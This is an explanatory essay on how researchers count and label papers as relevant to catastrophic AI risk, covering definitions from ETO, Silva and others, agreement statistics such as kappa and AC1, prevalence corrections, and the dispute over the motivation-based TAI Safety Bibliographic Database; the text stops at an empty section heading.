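# Labeling research papers as relevant to catastrophic AI risk

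## What it means to label a paper as relevant to catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of very large-scale harm from artificial intelligence, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. Existential risk is the extreme part of it, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Several groups have tried to measure the growing research literature on these risks by counting papers and sorting them by topic. Each count requires thousands of decisions, because a person or a program has to decide whether each paper belongs. Labeling a paper *catastrophe-relevant* means only that it bears on catastrophic AI risk under a stated rule, and changing the rule would change the label on some papers.

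### Who wants the label, and why nobody supplies it

Funders can use these labels to see which problems other researchers already cover. For example, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, runs a grant program for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend and to stay under their control). Total support had reached £27 million when the first 60 grants were announced. Field-builders, who recruit and train researchers for a young field, have a similar need. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, presents a dataset that its team built because they wanted an overview to set research priorities and could not find an existing one.

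Policy analysts use the label when advising governments. *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) compared four methods of identifying papers on AI in general, which are much easier to identify than papers on catastrophic risk. The share of papers with an author at a Chinese institution ranged from 35% to 44% depending on the method, so an analyst's conclusions about how countries compare could also depend on the method.

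Nobody can simply look up whether a paper is relevant to catastrophic AI risk. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) says there is no authoritative definition even of AI safety research, let alone of the part concerned with catastrophic risk. The preprint server arXiv, where much machine learning research first appears, sorts computer science into about forty categories, but its *Category Taxonomy* has none for AI safety or catastrophic risk. A study of whether a chatbot can help design a pathogen might be filed under Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning, Cryptography and Security, or Computers and Society. Conference tracks are no better a guide. The call for papers for the AAAI conference's 2026 track on AI alignment, reprinted in Language Log's *Alignment*, listed the control of superintelligent systems alongside public participation and the explanation of models to "a diverse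 set of stakeholders".

A new alignment journal will probably not settle which papers are relevant to catastrophic AI risk. *The Alignment Journal*, a 2026 announcement, invited submissions from researchers whose papers had been selected and set October as the month for opening submissions to everyone. The journal's founders, in *An alignment journal*, call alignment a "broad and often contested label" and decline to judge papers on confident estimates of their long-term effect on the world. Acceptance will certify that a paper is sound and deepens understanding, not that it bears on catastrophic risk.

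Indexes of the scientific literature have the same gap. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University built its own topic labels, including one for AI safety, but such work takes time and a well-resourced team, according to CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*.

### AI safety is a different label

Most counts measure AI safety research, and readers easily mistake them for counts of research on catastrophe. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 safety articles for 2018 to 2023, some 2% of all AI research. It used a definition that ETO calls very broad, which includes robustness, explainability and unwanted bias. A paper on keeping a car's vision system accurate in fog can qualify, though it has little bearing on catastrophe. The definition also excludes work on how the spread of AI might eventually destabilize governments,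 because the effect is too indirect, even though many people would call that a catastrophic risk. So safety papers and catastrophe-relevant papers overlap, but neither group contains the other.

Even a narrow definition of safety includes much research that isn't obviously about catastrophic risk. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) sorted 69,290 conference papers and counted as safety only research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against threats such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. That left 2,182 papers, of which 72% were on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) or alignment training. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were on four topics whose names suggest catastrophic risk: control, scheming and deception, evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and biological risk.

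Silva takes the 28 papers as the amount of research on catastrophic risk. Another reader could count all 2,182 papers in the class, because its definition mentions loss of control and catastrophe. A third could add to the 28 only the 113 papers on scalable oversight, which concerns supervising systems too capable for people to check unaided, and get 141. The papers and their topic labels are the same in each case, but the result ranges from 0.04% of the corpus to 3.1%, a factor of 78. The results differ because each reader makes a different decision about which topics count, so better sorting would not remove the difference.

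*How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts 2,328 safety papers among 55,794, but does not score papers for relevance to existential risk. The team wanted to include such a score, but found that language models were poor at judging relevance and that people's judgments were sometimes contradictory.

### Four choices behind every count

Anyone who labels papers as relevant to catastrophic AI risk must choose which documents to include, how much of each to read, what rule to apply, and who or what will apply it.

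Researchers choose the corpus, the set of documents to be labeled, before labeling starts. Silva used main-track papers from ten conferences from 2020 to 2025, which excluded workshops, journals, preprints and industry reports. Only the title and abstract of each paper were read. This requires little reading and treats every paper alike, but a discussion of loss of control in the body of a paper doesn't affect the label if the abstract never mentions it.

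The rule is usually a codebook, a set of written definitions with instructions for borderline cases. Silva calls these definitions the study's main design decision. Even small details affect how papers are labeled. Silva's codebook assigns each paper to exactly one class according to its main focus, so a paper divided evenly between privacy and misuse must be placed in one or the other. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, covered some of the same conferences but scored papers on a scale from 0 for pure ethics to 1 for pure safety, and 609 of their 6,442 papers came out mixed. Their definition of safety also included robustness and explainability, which Silva put in a separate class.

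That leaves the labeler, of which there are four main kinds.

Keyword search selects every paper whose title or abstract contains a term from a prepared list. Roytburg and Miller wrote 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms by hand, then had a language model check each paper that matched at least one term.

A trained classifier is a statistical model that researchers fit to labeled examples and then run on unlabeled papers. Schoeberl and colleagues trained theirs on the subject tags that authors and volunteer editors attach to arXiv papers.

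An LLM labeler is a large language model that receives the codebook in its prompt and returns a label for each paper. Silva used two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, one for a cheap pass over all the papers and then the other for a more detailed pass over the candidates.

In expert coding, people who know the field read each paper or abstract and assign the label themselves. This is often combined with automation, as in *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, where GPT-4o proposed categories and the authors reviewed and changed them.

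### Measuring a labeler on a rare label

To say how good a labeler is, one needs something to compare it with. A reference standard is a set of papers whose labels everyone agrees to treat as correct. Against it, each of the labeler's decisions is a true positive (TP, a relevant paper that it flags), a false positive (FP, an irrelevant paper that it flags), a false negative (FN, a relevant paper that it misses) or a true negative (an irrelevant paper that it leaves alone). Two measures follow:

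precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of flagged papers that really are relevant. Recall is the share of relevant papers that the labeler flags.

Papers relevant to catastrophic AI risk are likely to be rare in any general corpus, so a method that wrongly flags only a small share of irrelevant papers can still flag more irrelevant papers than relevant ones. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 papers, of which 100 are relevant, and a method finds 90% of the relevant papers and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It would flag 90 relevant papers and 198 irrelevant ones.

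| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The labeler flags 90 of the 100 relevant papers, so its recall is 90%. It also wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 irrelevant papers, or 198. Only 90 of the 288 flagged papers are relevant, which is a precision of 31%. Someone who counts the flagged papers will report that 2.9% of the corpus is relevant to catastrophic AI risk, when the true share is 1%.

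Often there is no reference standard, and researchers instead check whether two labelers agree with each other. Raw agreement flatters them, because two labelers who both say "no" nearly all the time will agree nearly all the time even if neither reads a word. Cohen's kappa, written κ, subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If A is the observed agreement and C the chance agreement, then

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C), where C = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

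and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of papers that each labeler flags. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Gwet's AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed in 2008, has the same outer form and a different chance term:

AC1 = (A − C) / (1 − C), where C = 2q(1 − q) and q = (p₁ + p₂) / 2

The change in how chance agreement is estimated matters when most papers get the same label. Kappa's estimate then approaches 1, which leaves the labelers little room to do better than chance, but AC1's estimate never exceeds one half. *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, which analyzes how kappa can be low even when agreement is high, found that kappa began to fall once one label covered more than about 60% of cases, while AC1 stayed close to the observed agreement.

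In Silva's study, two language models judged whether each candidate paper's safety or ethics concern was central enough to include the paper. They agreed 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.46, whereas AC1 was 0.79. These two measures correct for chance agreement differently, and the gap between them was large because 77% of the candidates passed. The published figures imply that chance agreement was roughly 70% under kappa's formula and roughly 30% under AC1's.

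AC1 avoids unfairly low scores when a label is rare, but it can also give a high score to a labeler that finds nothing, so a study of a rare label needs to report precision and recall as well. As two labelers, the method in the table and the reference standard agree on 97.9% of papers, with a kappa of 0.46 and an AC1 of 0.98. A method that flags no papers would raise agreement to 99% and AC1 to 0.99, while kappa would drop to 0. This useless labeler gets a higher AC1 than the fairly good one because nearly all of the agreement is on papers that neither the method nor the reference standard marked as relevant.

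The usual verbal grades also need care. On Landis and Koch's widely used scale, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", but *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* reports that Landis and Koch admitted the cut-offs were arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* adds that the scale does not apply to AC1.

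### Correcting the count

The inflated 2.9% in the example is recoverable if one knows how often the method errs. Write *f* for the false-positive rate, the share of irrelevant papers that the method flags. Flagged papers come from two sources, so

apparent share = recall × true share + *f* × (1 − true share)

and solving for the true share gives

true share = (apparent share − *f*) / (recall − *f*)

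With the numbers from the table, the formula gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.0088 / 0.88 = 0.01, the correct 1%. Statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The correction adjusts only the total. It does not show which 198 of the 288 flagged papers are false alarms, so a funder who wants a list of the relevant papers still has to read the flagged ones.

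When the label is rare, the correction is also sensitive to small errors in the measured false-positive rate. Suppose the true false-positive rate is 2% and the corrected share should be 1%. If the researchers measure the false-positive rate as 1.5%, the corrected share becomes 1.6%. If they measure it as 2.5%, the corrected share becomes 0.4%, and at 3% it turns negative. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the formula returns an impossible negative share whenever the apparent share is below the assumed false-positive rate. An error in recall does far less harm. Assuming a recall of 80% instead of 90% changes the corrected share only from 1% to 1.1%.

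Estimating a 2% false-positive rate to within half a percentage point, with the usual 95% confidence, takes about 3,000 irrelevant papers with trustworthy labels. Real checks tend to be smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the same correction to a language model that judged whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar, and measured the model's errors on 164 pairs. The model misjudged three of the 94 dissimilar pairs, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. This may have been enough for that study's purposes, but in the invented corpus a rate of 3.2% would exceed the entire apparent share.

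Recall is hard to measure for another reason. The ten relevant papers that the method missed are among 9,712 unflagged ones. A checker who reads 500 of these at random will more likely than not find none, and may wrongly conclude that the method misses nothing. If a method flags no papers, the formula has nothing to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about an automated checker that caught only about a fifth of the errors it was meant to find. Getting zero papers on catastrophic risk from a keyword list is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

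The correction needs a trusted reference standard because the two error rates can't be determined from the method's own output. Agreement between two methods doesn't establish the rates either, since both methods may make the same mistake. The rates must also hold across the whole corpus, and those measured on conference abstracts may not apply to forum posts or policy reports. The reference standard for a disease might be a slower and better test, but for relevance to catastrophic risk it can only be the judgment of people applying a rule. If careful people apply the rule differently, the "true share" that the formula recovers depends on who read the papers.

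### Four views of the rule

There are four views on what should make a paper count as relevant to catastrophic AI risk. Under a subject-matter rule, a paper counts if its topic is a catastrophic threat or a defense against one, whatever its authors intended. Under a motivation rule, it counts if its authors did the work to reduce catastrophic risk, even if the topic looks ordinary. Under an expected-effect rule, it counts if its results are likely to change the chance of a catastrophe, which can include papers by people who never considered catastrophic risk. The fourth view is that the separate category should be dropped, because a line between catastrophic and other harms misleads more than it informs.

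## Judging relevance by subject matter

The simplest way to decide whether a paper bears on catastrophic AI risk is by its subject. A labeler using this method would include a paper that tests whether a chatbot can help someone make a nerve agent and exclude one about making image search faster. The labeler doesn't need to know why the researchers did the work or guess what it will lead to.

The strongest argument for this rule is that other people can apply it and check the results. A research team can write the rule down, give it to strangers and compare their labels. When two labelers disagree, they can often find the sentence in the codebook that they read differently. They also don't need to agree on how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who thinks AI will never escape human control and someone who expects it to do so within ten years can both recognize a paper on the subject. They would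 have much more trouble agreeing on how much the paper reduces the danger.

Some evidence suggests that labelers can apply subject rules consistently. Silva gave two language models the same definitions, and they agreed 95% of the time (kappa 0.85) on whether a paper belonged under safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. They agreed much less on how central the concern was (kappa 0.46), and AC1 gives the same ordering. However, agreement is little evidence that the definitions are good.

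### The Emerging Technology Observatory's definition

ETO has published an unusually detailed subject rule for AI safety in general. The rule underlies the figures in ETO's Research Almanac, a public dashboard of research trends. The dashboard's pages have covered 2019 to 2024 since the update described in ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. CSET analysts helped draft the rule, and CSET staff tested it by using it to label articles over several rounds of revision. ETO then trained a classifier to imitate their labels.

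The core sentence defines AI safety research as research "focused on ensuring that AI systems effectively perform their intended functions" in real-world conditions, "with minimal adverse side effects". The idea is that a system can do well on its training and test data and still fail after release, when it meets different data, different demands or hostile users.

ETO uses "focused on" to mean that safety must be the paper's main subject, so a short impact assessment in an otherwise unrelated paper isn't enough. The subject must also be "directly and proximately" related to making deployed systems work safely. A philosophy paper arguing that utilitarian ethics is better than its rivals, and that AI developers should therefore adopt it, probably doesn't count, but a paper on methods for making AI systems follow utilitarian values probably does. A paper on a better general method for training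 models probably doesn't count, even though more accurate models may also be more robust.

Labelers often can't tell what a system's developers intended, so they assume that nobody intends what a reasonable outsider would condemn. A self-driving car that kills someone has therefore failed at its function, even if nobody wrote "don't kill people" in the specification. Side effects must also pass the "directly and proximately" test, meaning they must result from what the deployed system itself does.

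ETO's definition of safety research comes with lists of topics. Robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, alignment with human values, and the monitoring and control of AI systems ordinarily count. So do reward specification (getting a system to pursue the goal its designers intend), testing systems where people will use them, and training for users and developers. Arguments about what fairness or ethics should mean ordinarily don't count, and neither does most research on privacy-preserving machine learning. ETO also leaves out research agendas, studies of AI research (such as its own counts of safety papers), and the use of AI against problems that exist independently of it, such as crime and network intrusions.

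Governance measures that affect how a system performs are a listed topic, but ETO considers public policy papers less likely to qualify because most concern incentives for the people who build AI rather than how to build it safely. Papers that mainly reframe a problem or pose questions for future work are also less likely to qualify. If a paper's argument, subject or relevance to AI is unclear, the labeler leaves it out.

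### What this means for catastrophic risk

Much research with no obvious connection to catastrophe meets this definition. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* listed gender bias, algorithmic fairness and explainable machine learning among the notable clusters of safety papers, along with data poisoning (tampering with training data) and detecting inputs that differ from a model's training data. Papers on AI destabilizing governments, however, fail the "directly and proximately" test.

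That test helps keep a safety category from expanding to include all of computer science. It's less suitable for catastrophes, because many of them would require a long chain of events. A paper on how competition between AI companies might make them less cautious would probably fail the test, and the presumption against policy papers might also exclude it.

ETO's definition leaves another gap because it relies on intentions. What counts as a side effect depends on what the system's creator or deployer wants, and labelers assume good intentions only when they have no direct evidence of intent. If a government openly builds an AI system to crush all opposition and it works as planned, then under a literal reading of the definition, the harm is the system's function and not a side effect. A paper on preventing that harm might therefore not count.

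A paper that sets out the open problems in controlling AI systems smarter than people would be excluded because it is a research agenda, even if it dealt directly with human extinction.

### Narrower rules

Other teams start with the catastrophes that AI might cause. Silva took the study's narrow definition of safety from frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which leading AI companies say what they will do if their models become sufficiently dangerous. Most of these frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and loss of control. Silva's list of threats follows theirs and includes help with building these weapons (often called "uplift").

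Silva chose this definition because it covers the risks that can oblige a company to act. It's narrower than the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, which also covers malfunctions and risks to society as a whole. The frameworks differ, however. The chipmaker NVIDIA's covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and the AI company Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use, so a labeler who followed those two would label some papers on bias as relevant.

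The two definitions treat several common kinds of paper differently:

| Subject of the paper | ETO | Silva |
|---|---|---|
| Social bias in a language model | Counts | Ethics, unless the paper treats it mainly as a frontier-safety problem |
| Robustness of a narrow image classifier | Counts | Reliability |
| Adversarial attacks on a large language model | Counts | Safety |
| Explanations for people affected by a decision | Counts | Ethics |
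| General insight into how models reason | Counts | Safety, even if the model is a toy |
| Privacy-preserving training | Usually doesn't count | Ethics |
| AI policy | Less likely to count | Can count, as a subfield of safety |

Changing the definition of safety can change how a large share of papers are labeled. Roytburg and Miller used a broad definition, and 1,882 of the papers they labeled as safety also appeared in Silva's corpus. Silva's first pass put only 27% of these under safety, with 31% under reliability, 32% under general machine learning and 10% under ethics. The two studies agreed much more about ethics, where 81% of the papers kept their label. They also used different language models, so the definitions may not explain the whole difference, but random error would not easily explain why they disagreed so much more about safety than about ethics.

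The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, based its rule on the size of the harm. In *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, it counted technical research on developing AI systems that are "unlikely to pose large-scale misuse or accident risks". This avoids a fixed list of weapons, but the labeler still has to decide which risks are large-scale. The rule covers only the development of AI systems, so it excludes research on making models harder to steal, correcting systems already in use, and using AI to defend against cyberattacks, even though the Institute says such research might also reduce large-scale risks.

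A rule can also limit relevance to papers on certain kinds of AI system. For *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI, an organization that follows AI safety in China, included only papers on frontier models, meaning mainly large models and AI models for scientific research. It chose this limit to get a clearly defined dataset, and acknowledged that it left out many safety-relevant papers on smaller models. The dataset still covered a fairly broad range of harms. It included papers on watermarking AI-generated text and detecting deepfakes, which address problems that many people would not call catastrophic risks.

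### Labeling by subfield

Judging every paper against a definition is slow. A popular shortcut is to sort papers into subfields, decide once which subfields are relevant, and count every paper in those subfields as relevant. Anyone who disagrees about a subfield can remove it and recount.

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, did something close to this. They looked for research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (systems that learn what their objective should be). They grouped papers into clusters that cite one another and discarded a cluster if fewer than 40% of the papers they sampled from it looked relevant to AI safety. This left eight clusters containing 15,197 papers. They estimated that between 79% and 96% of the papers in the five clusters on robustness and interpretability were relevant.

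Those percentages are for relevance to safety, and relevance to catastrophe might be far lower. The largest robustness cluster had 4,406 papers, almost all on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. In one of the papers that introduced the idea, an image classifier labeled slightly altered photographs of a school bus and a dog as ostriches. That is a real safety problem, but it's not clear how many of the thousands of papers that followed would help prevent a catastrophe.

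The cost of the shortcut is easy to work out. Suppose a subfield has *N* papers and a share *r* of them is relevant to catastrophic risk. Then

papers wrongly included if the subfield is on the list = *N* × (1 − *r*)

papers wrongly excluded if it is off the list = *N* × *r*

If *r* is close to 0 or 1, one of the two choices produces almost no errors. Research on AI and biological weapons is an easy case, because nearly all of it is presumably relevant. If a large subfield has a middling *r*, either choice will produce many errors.

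Interpretability and alignment training are the hard cases for this reason, and they are also among the biggest subfields. Together, they or their nearest equivalents make up roughly half the safety papers in the datasets of Silva and *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, and 50 of the 80 in *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies*.

Interpretability might one day show whether a model has dangerous capabilities or is deceiving its developers. *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies* describes a study that located concepts such as deception and power-seeking inside a language model and changed the model's behavior by strengthening or weakening them. The study's researchers claimed only that the approach could plausibly help with safety. Other work also called interpretability helps a bank explain why it refused a loan.

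Toner and Acharya called interpretability "far more of a judgment call" than robustness. They left out work on robots that move in ways people can anticipate and on tools for visualizing data. They also left out research on models whose internal variables correspond to separate features of the world, since researchers often do it for other reasons. They found one cluster particularly unclear because it mixed studies of how models represent language with general work on building better language models.

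Other teams used different criteria. Silva counts general insights into how models reason as relevant, even if they come from toy models. Concordia AI counted only work on frontier models, and *The State of AI Safety in China* gives this as part of the reason interpretability made up so little of its dataset.

Even a low value of *r* matters in a subfield this big. If only one in 20 of Silva's 761 interpretability papers were relevant to catastrophic risk, that would be 38 papers, more than Silva's 28 on the topics whose names suggest catastrophic risk. Leaving interpretability off the list would miss all 38, while including it would add 723 irrelevant papers.

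Alignment training means adjusting a model so that it behaves as people want. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that people rate highly. According to *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, researchers first developed the method for safety, but it also makes chatbots more helpful. Alignment training also includes debate, a speculative method in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. This might allow the judge to supervise systems too capable for a person to check unaided. A subfield label therefore groups a paper on debate with one on making chatbots more polite.

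The list also depends on who writes it. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) includes privacy, though neither ETO nor Silva would count most privacy research as safety. Its author, a postdoctoral researcher at the Berkeley AI safety research center CHAI, calls it rough and probably biased toward the areas they know best.

### Shared vocabulary

Critics of subject rules can object that a topic label doesn't distinguish papers that would help in a catastrophe from papers that only use the same words. Sometimes the cause is careless reading. "Alignment" can mean lining up two images, and "bias" can be a purely statistical term. Silva found that some of the papers Roytburg and Miller had labeled as safety used safety vocabulary in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning, where the word describes a cautious way of estimating rewards. A better labeler or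 a clearer codebook can fix mistakes like these.

Even if the labeler reads perfectly, a label based on subject matter doesn't reflect how useful a paper is. For example, two papers might both present a method for detecting deception from a model's internal workings, but one method works only on tiny models, while the other still works on a powerful model that is trying to hide what it's doing. A rule based on subject matter has to give both papers the same label, even though only the second would be much use in an emergency.

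*How much of ML research is about AI safety* acknowledges that its safety class can include papers on narrow topics that are only "vaguely relevant to realistic AI risks". It scores each safety paper on a seven-point rubric for how centrally the paper addresses safety, but a paper can be entirely about safety without helping to reduce those risks.

How much this matters depends on what the label is for. Someone who wants to know how many researchers are working on biological risk needs a subject label, whether or not the papers are any good. A funder can't use that label to find out how well protected the world is against biological risk.

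### Estimates for a stated definition

Defenders of subject rules can reply that the rules were only meant to give an estimate under a stated definition. ETO's *Documentation* says there is no objectively correct answer to whether an article is AI safety research, and that ETO aims to capture articles experts would consider highly relevant. ETO also warns readers who care mostly about longer-term risks that its figures may cover different research from what they have in mind.

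This is a fair reply to anyone who accuses ETO of miscounting research on catastrophe, because ETO wasn't counting it, but it doesn't help a reader who needs that count. ETO notes that its classifier sometimes flags papers that don't meet the definition. A better classifier would make fewer of these errors, but even a perfect one would include papers on gender bias and exclude papers on collapsing governments.

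Caveats also tend to get lost when a number is repeated. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) reported ETO's finding that safety makes up 2% of AI research, and explained that the researchers had chosen a broad definition that went beyond existential risks. But it also discussed the movement to prevent "runaway AI systems", so a hurried reader could easily think that 2% of AI research is about preventing them.

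The 2% isn't a reliable upper limit either, even though ETO's definition is broad. The definition leaves out most policy research and all research agendas, some of which deal with catastrophe. The share also depends on the corpus. Silva's definition is much narrower than ETO's, yet it gave a higher share, 3.1%, in a corpus of papers from ten leading conferences that extended two years past ETO's.

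Researchers can make their estimates more useful by publishing every paper's label, so that readers can apply a different rule. Silva suggests that readers who prefer a broader definition can add the reliability papers to the safety papers. But readers can only use distinctions that the labeler recorded. The topic labels let them include or exclude all 761 interpretability papers, but not pick out the ones that would help in a catastrophe.

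## Judging relevance by motivation

A rule based on subject matter gives two papers on the same topic the same label, even if one team chose the topic to make future AI systems safer and the other chose it to improve a photo app. A rule based on motivation would label only the first team's paper as relevant.

People who are trying to solve a problem will probably produce more that helps with it than people who happen to work on related topics, so motivation has some intuitive appeal as a test of relevance. It is hard to apply, though, because a labeler can see a paper's topic but usually can't see why anyone wrote it.

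### The TAI Safety Bibliographic Database

Riedel and Deibel state this view most fully in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020). They collected research on the safety of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They wanted to help donors assess organizations by their research output and to give later projects a bibliography to build on. One such project, *AI Safety Papers*, is a website for browsing the collection.

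The first version had about 930 items. About 360 of them were formal publications and manuscripts from 2016 to 2020 with ties to 17 organizations that focused at least partly on TAI safety. Riedel and Deibel aimed for near-complete coverage of this group. Their coverage of everything else, including older work and work from other institutions, was patchier.

The first of the five criteria for including a paper is based on motivation. It requires the paper's contents to be "directly motivated by, and substantively inform," the challenge of ensuring good outcomes from transformative AI (TAI). The paper doesn't have to mention TAI, but it is excluded if it would probably have been written without any concern about TAI safety.

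The second criterion requires substantive content on safety, not just on AI capabilities. Riedel and Deibel gave speculative papers the benefit of the doubt, so they generally included work on the foundations of decision theory for artificial general intelligence. They generally excluded work on the safety of self-driving cars. The third criterion is that the intended readers must be researchers. This rules out popular books, and papers that merely try to recruit people, but not Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which contains a lot of research despite its wide audience. The fourth is a very low standard of quality, met by anything acceptable to arXiv, although blog posts also had to be notable. The fifth is that peer review isn't required.

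Riedel and Deibel also kept papers they found in other bibliographies but rejected, and they tagged borderline cases so they could reconsider them. Readers who disagree with their judgments can therefore see at least some of the papers they rejected.

### What the counterfactual test is for

Riedel, a research scientist at NTT Research's Physics & Informatics Lab, explained the thinking behind the criteria in the comments on the announcement. There were four requirements:

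1. The criteria shouldn't depend on how important or good a paper is, because that was too hard for the two of them to assess.
2. Papers explicitly about TAI safety should be in.
3. A paper shouldn't get in merely by being relevant to TAI safety, because there are far too many of those.
4. A paper shouldn't be left out merely because it doesn't mention TAI safety. Some researchers work at institutions where mentioning it would seem too weird, and Riedel wanted to find and support them.

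Riedel might have given up the second or fourth requirement, but considered the first and third essential to keep the workload manageable.

The third and fourth requirements are hard to satisfy together. If a paper doesn't have to mention TAI, the labeler needs some other reason to accept one on, say, adversarial examples. Accepting it for its relevance would mean accepting nearly all the others on that topic too. Toner and Acharya's largest robustness cluster alone has more than four times as many papers as the whole database. Judging by motivation can let the labeler accept a few of these papers without accepting thousands.

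In this test, the labeler imagines a world where nobody worries about TAI and decides whether the paper would still exist. A paper on whether a superintelligent system would resist being switched off probably wouldn't, while one on helping a car's cameras see through fog would. For much of the research in between, the labeler has to guess how research would have developed without that worry.

The test is also ambiguous. It could mean that *these authors* wouldn't have written the paper, or that *nobody* would have produced much the same result. Suppose a worried researcher proves a theorem that another researcher without that worry would have proved a year later. The paper passes only on the first reading.

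On the second reading, a paper's label can also depend on when it was written. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as safety research, but companies now have commercial reasons to work on it. An early paper on the method might count as relevant while a similar paper today would not, even if both were equally useful for preventing a catastrophe. As the rest of the field adopts a line of safety research, fewer of its new papers would count.

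### The dispute over robustness papers

A robustness researcher challenged the database's choices in the comments. His first example was a pair of papers from the same year with the same first author, Dan Hendrycks. AugMix presented a way of training image classifiers to cope with unfamiliar distortions, and Common Corruptions measured how well classifiers cope with problems such as blur and noise. The database included AugMix but not Common Corruptions, which had four times the citations and would have easily topped the database's list for 2019. He said the main difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind.

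His second example was neural-network verification, which tries to prove that no small change to an input will change a model's output. The database included a paper he had written on this with Aditi Raghunathan, but left out papers by Eric Wong and Jeremy Cohen from Zico Kolter's group. He couldn't see why it should include his paper but not theirs.

Riedel agreed that the database favored safety organizations and that this wasn't fair. The most efficient ways to find papers were to ask such organizations for lists and to go through review articles, and researchers outside those organizations were hard to track. So the AugMix case isn't clear evidence that anyone misjudged a motive. Riedel and Deibel may never have come across Common Corruptions, in which case the fault lay in how they built the corpus, not in the rule.

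But Riedel didn't defend including AugMix and, on reflection, thought both Hendrycks papers would probably have been written even if nobody did research for the sake of TAI safety. Riedel added the missing papers by Hendrycks, Wong and Cohen for now, but expected to drop them at the next review because their motivation was too near-term.

The researcher replied that about half of DeepMind's papers in the database should then be removed too, since they covered almost the same topics and some built on Wong's work. Riedel said that most of them should be. This answer is consistent, but it shows how much the label depended on a judgment that the database's author was ready to reverse for a whole group of papers.

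The researcher also objected to the test itself, because he thought it unreasonable to require that a paper be irreplaceable. He accepted that similar papers would probably have appeared within three years, but believed that most of the included papers from DeepMind and the Berkeley center CHAI would fail the same test. He also worried that labelers asked to judge motives they cannot see would rely instead on whether a paper came from a well-known safety organization. Riedel agreed that focusing on motivation can contribute to this bias.

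The researcher imagined that a few people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long concerned with advanced AI, had worked on verification and gotten little attention from academics. He suspected that the database would have included their papers. Wong and Kolter's paper and the one he wrote with Raghunathan had in fact given the field promising approaches that many others were now building on. It would be strange to reward the imagined MIRI papers for having had less influence.

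Riedel thought MIRI's papers might well have been included, partly because MIRI would have explained the connection to TAI in terms a layperson could more easily see. Such an explanation might also lead a layperson to see a connection that isn't there. Faced with such an inconsistency, Riedel would lean toward leaving out both sets of papers.

The researcher suggested including at least the early papers that opened up an important line of work. Riedel liked the idea but couldn't carry it out. The database was a side project, and even after reading the abstracts, Riedel couldn't tell that the verification papers were notable. A citation count wouldn't have been enough, because only citations from papers on TAI safety mattered.

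### Two meanings of "motivation"

Riedel said that "motivation" was meant in a technical sense. It referred to what set a topic apart from the others someone could have studied, in particular whether the topic was unusually likely to lead to results on TAI safety, and not to an author's altruism.

Riedel's explanation avoids having to guess at researchers' motives, but it isn't the same as the written test. Suppose a team works on verification only because it wants reliable medical software, and verification is also a promising route to safe TAI. The team's paper would have existed anyway, so it fails the written test, but it passes under Riedel's explanation because its topic is promising. A worried researcher's paper on a hopeless idea gets the opposite results. Judging a paper by its topic's promise is mostly judging its expected effect, so the labeler needs the technical expertise that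 Riedel was trying to do without.

Judging strictly by people's actual goals also has odd results, because building a more powerful model could count as safety research while explaining how it works might not. In a discussion of Richard Ngo's *Defining alignment research*, which sorts research by its properties, one participant noted that many interpretability researchers just want to understand how neural networks work. Another accepted that such work would then be basic science and not alignment research. The first also guessed that some of the people who train Anthropic's largest models do so to study them for alignment.

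One forum contributor has suggested looking at incentives instead. Research would count if it had a chance of reducing existential risk from AI and if the market, governments and the public didn't already give companies enough reason to do it. Incentives are easier to investigate than a researcher's private reasons, and the test suits a donor who wants to pay for work that wouldn't otherwise happen. But it is a test of what to fund, and a paper that companies had strong commercial reasons to produce may still help prevent a catastrophe.

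### Whether other people can apply the test

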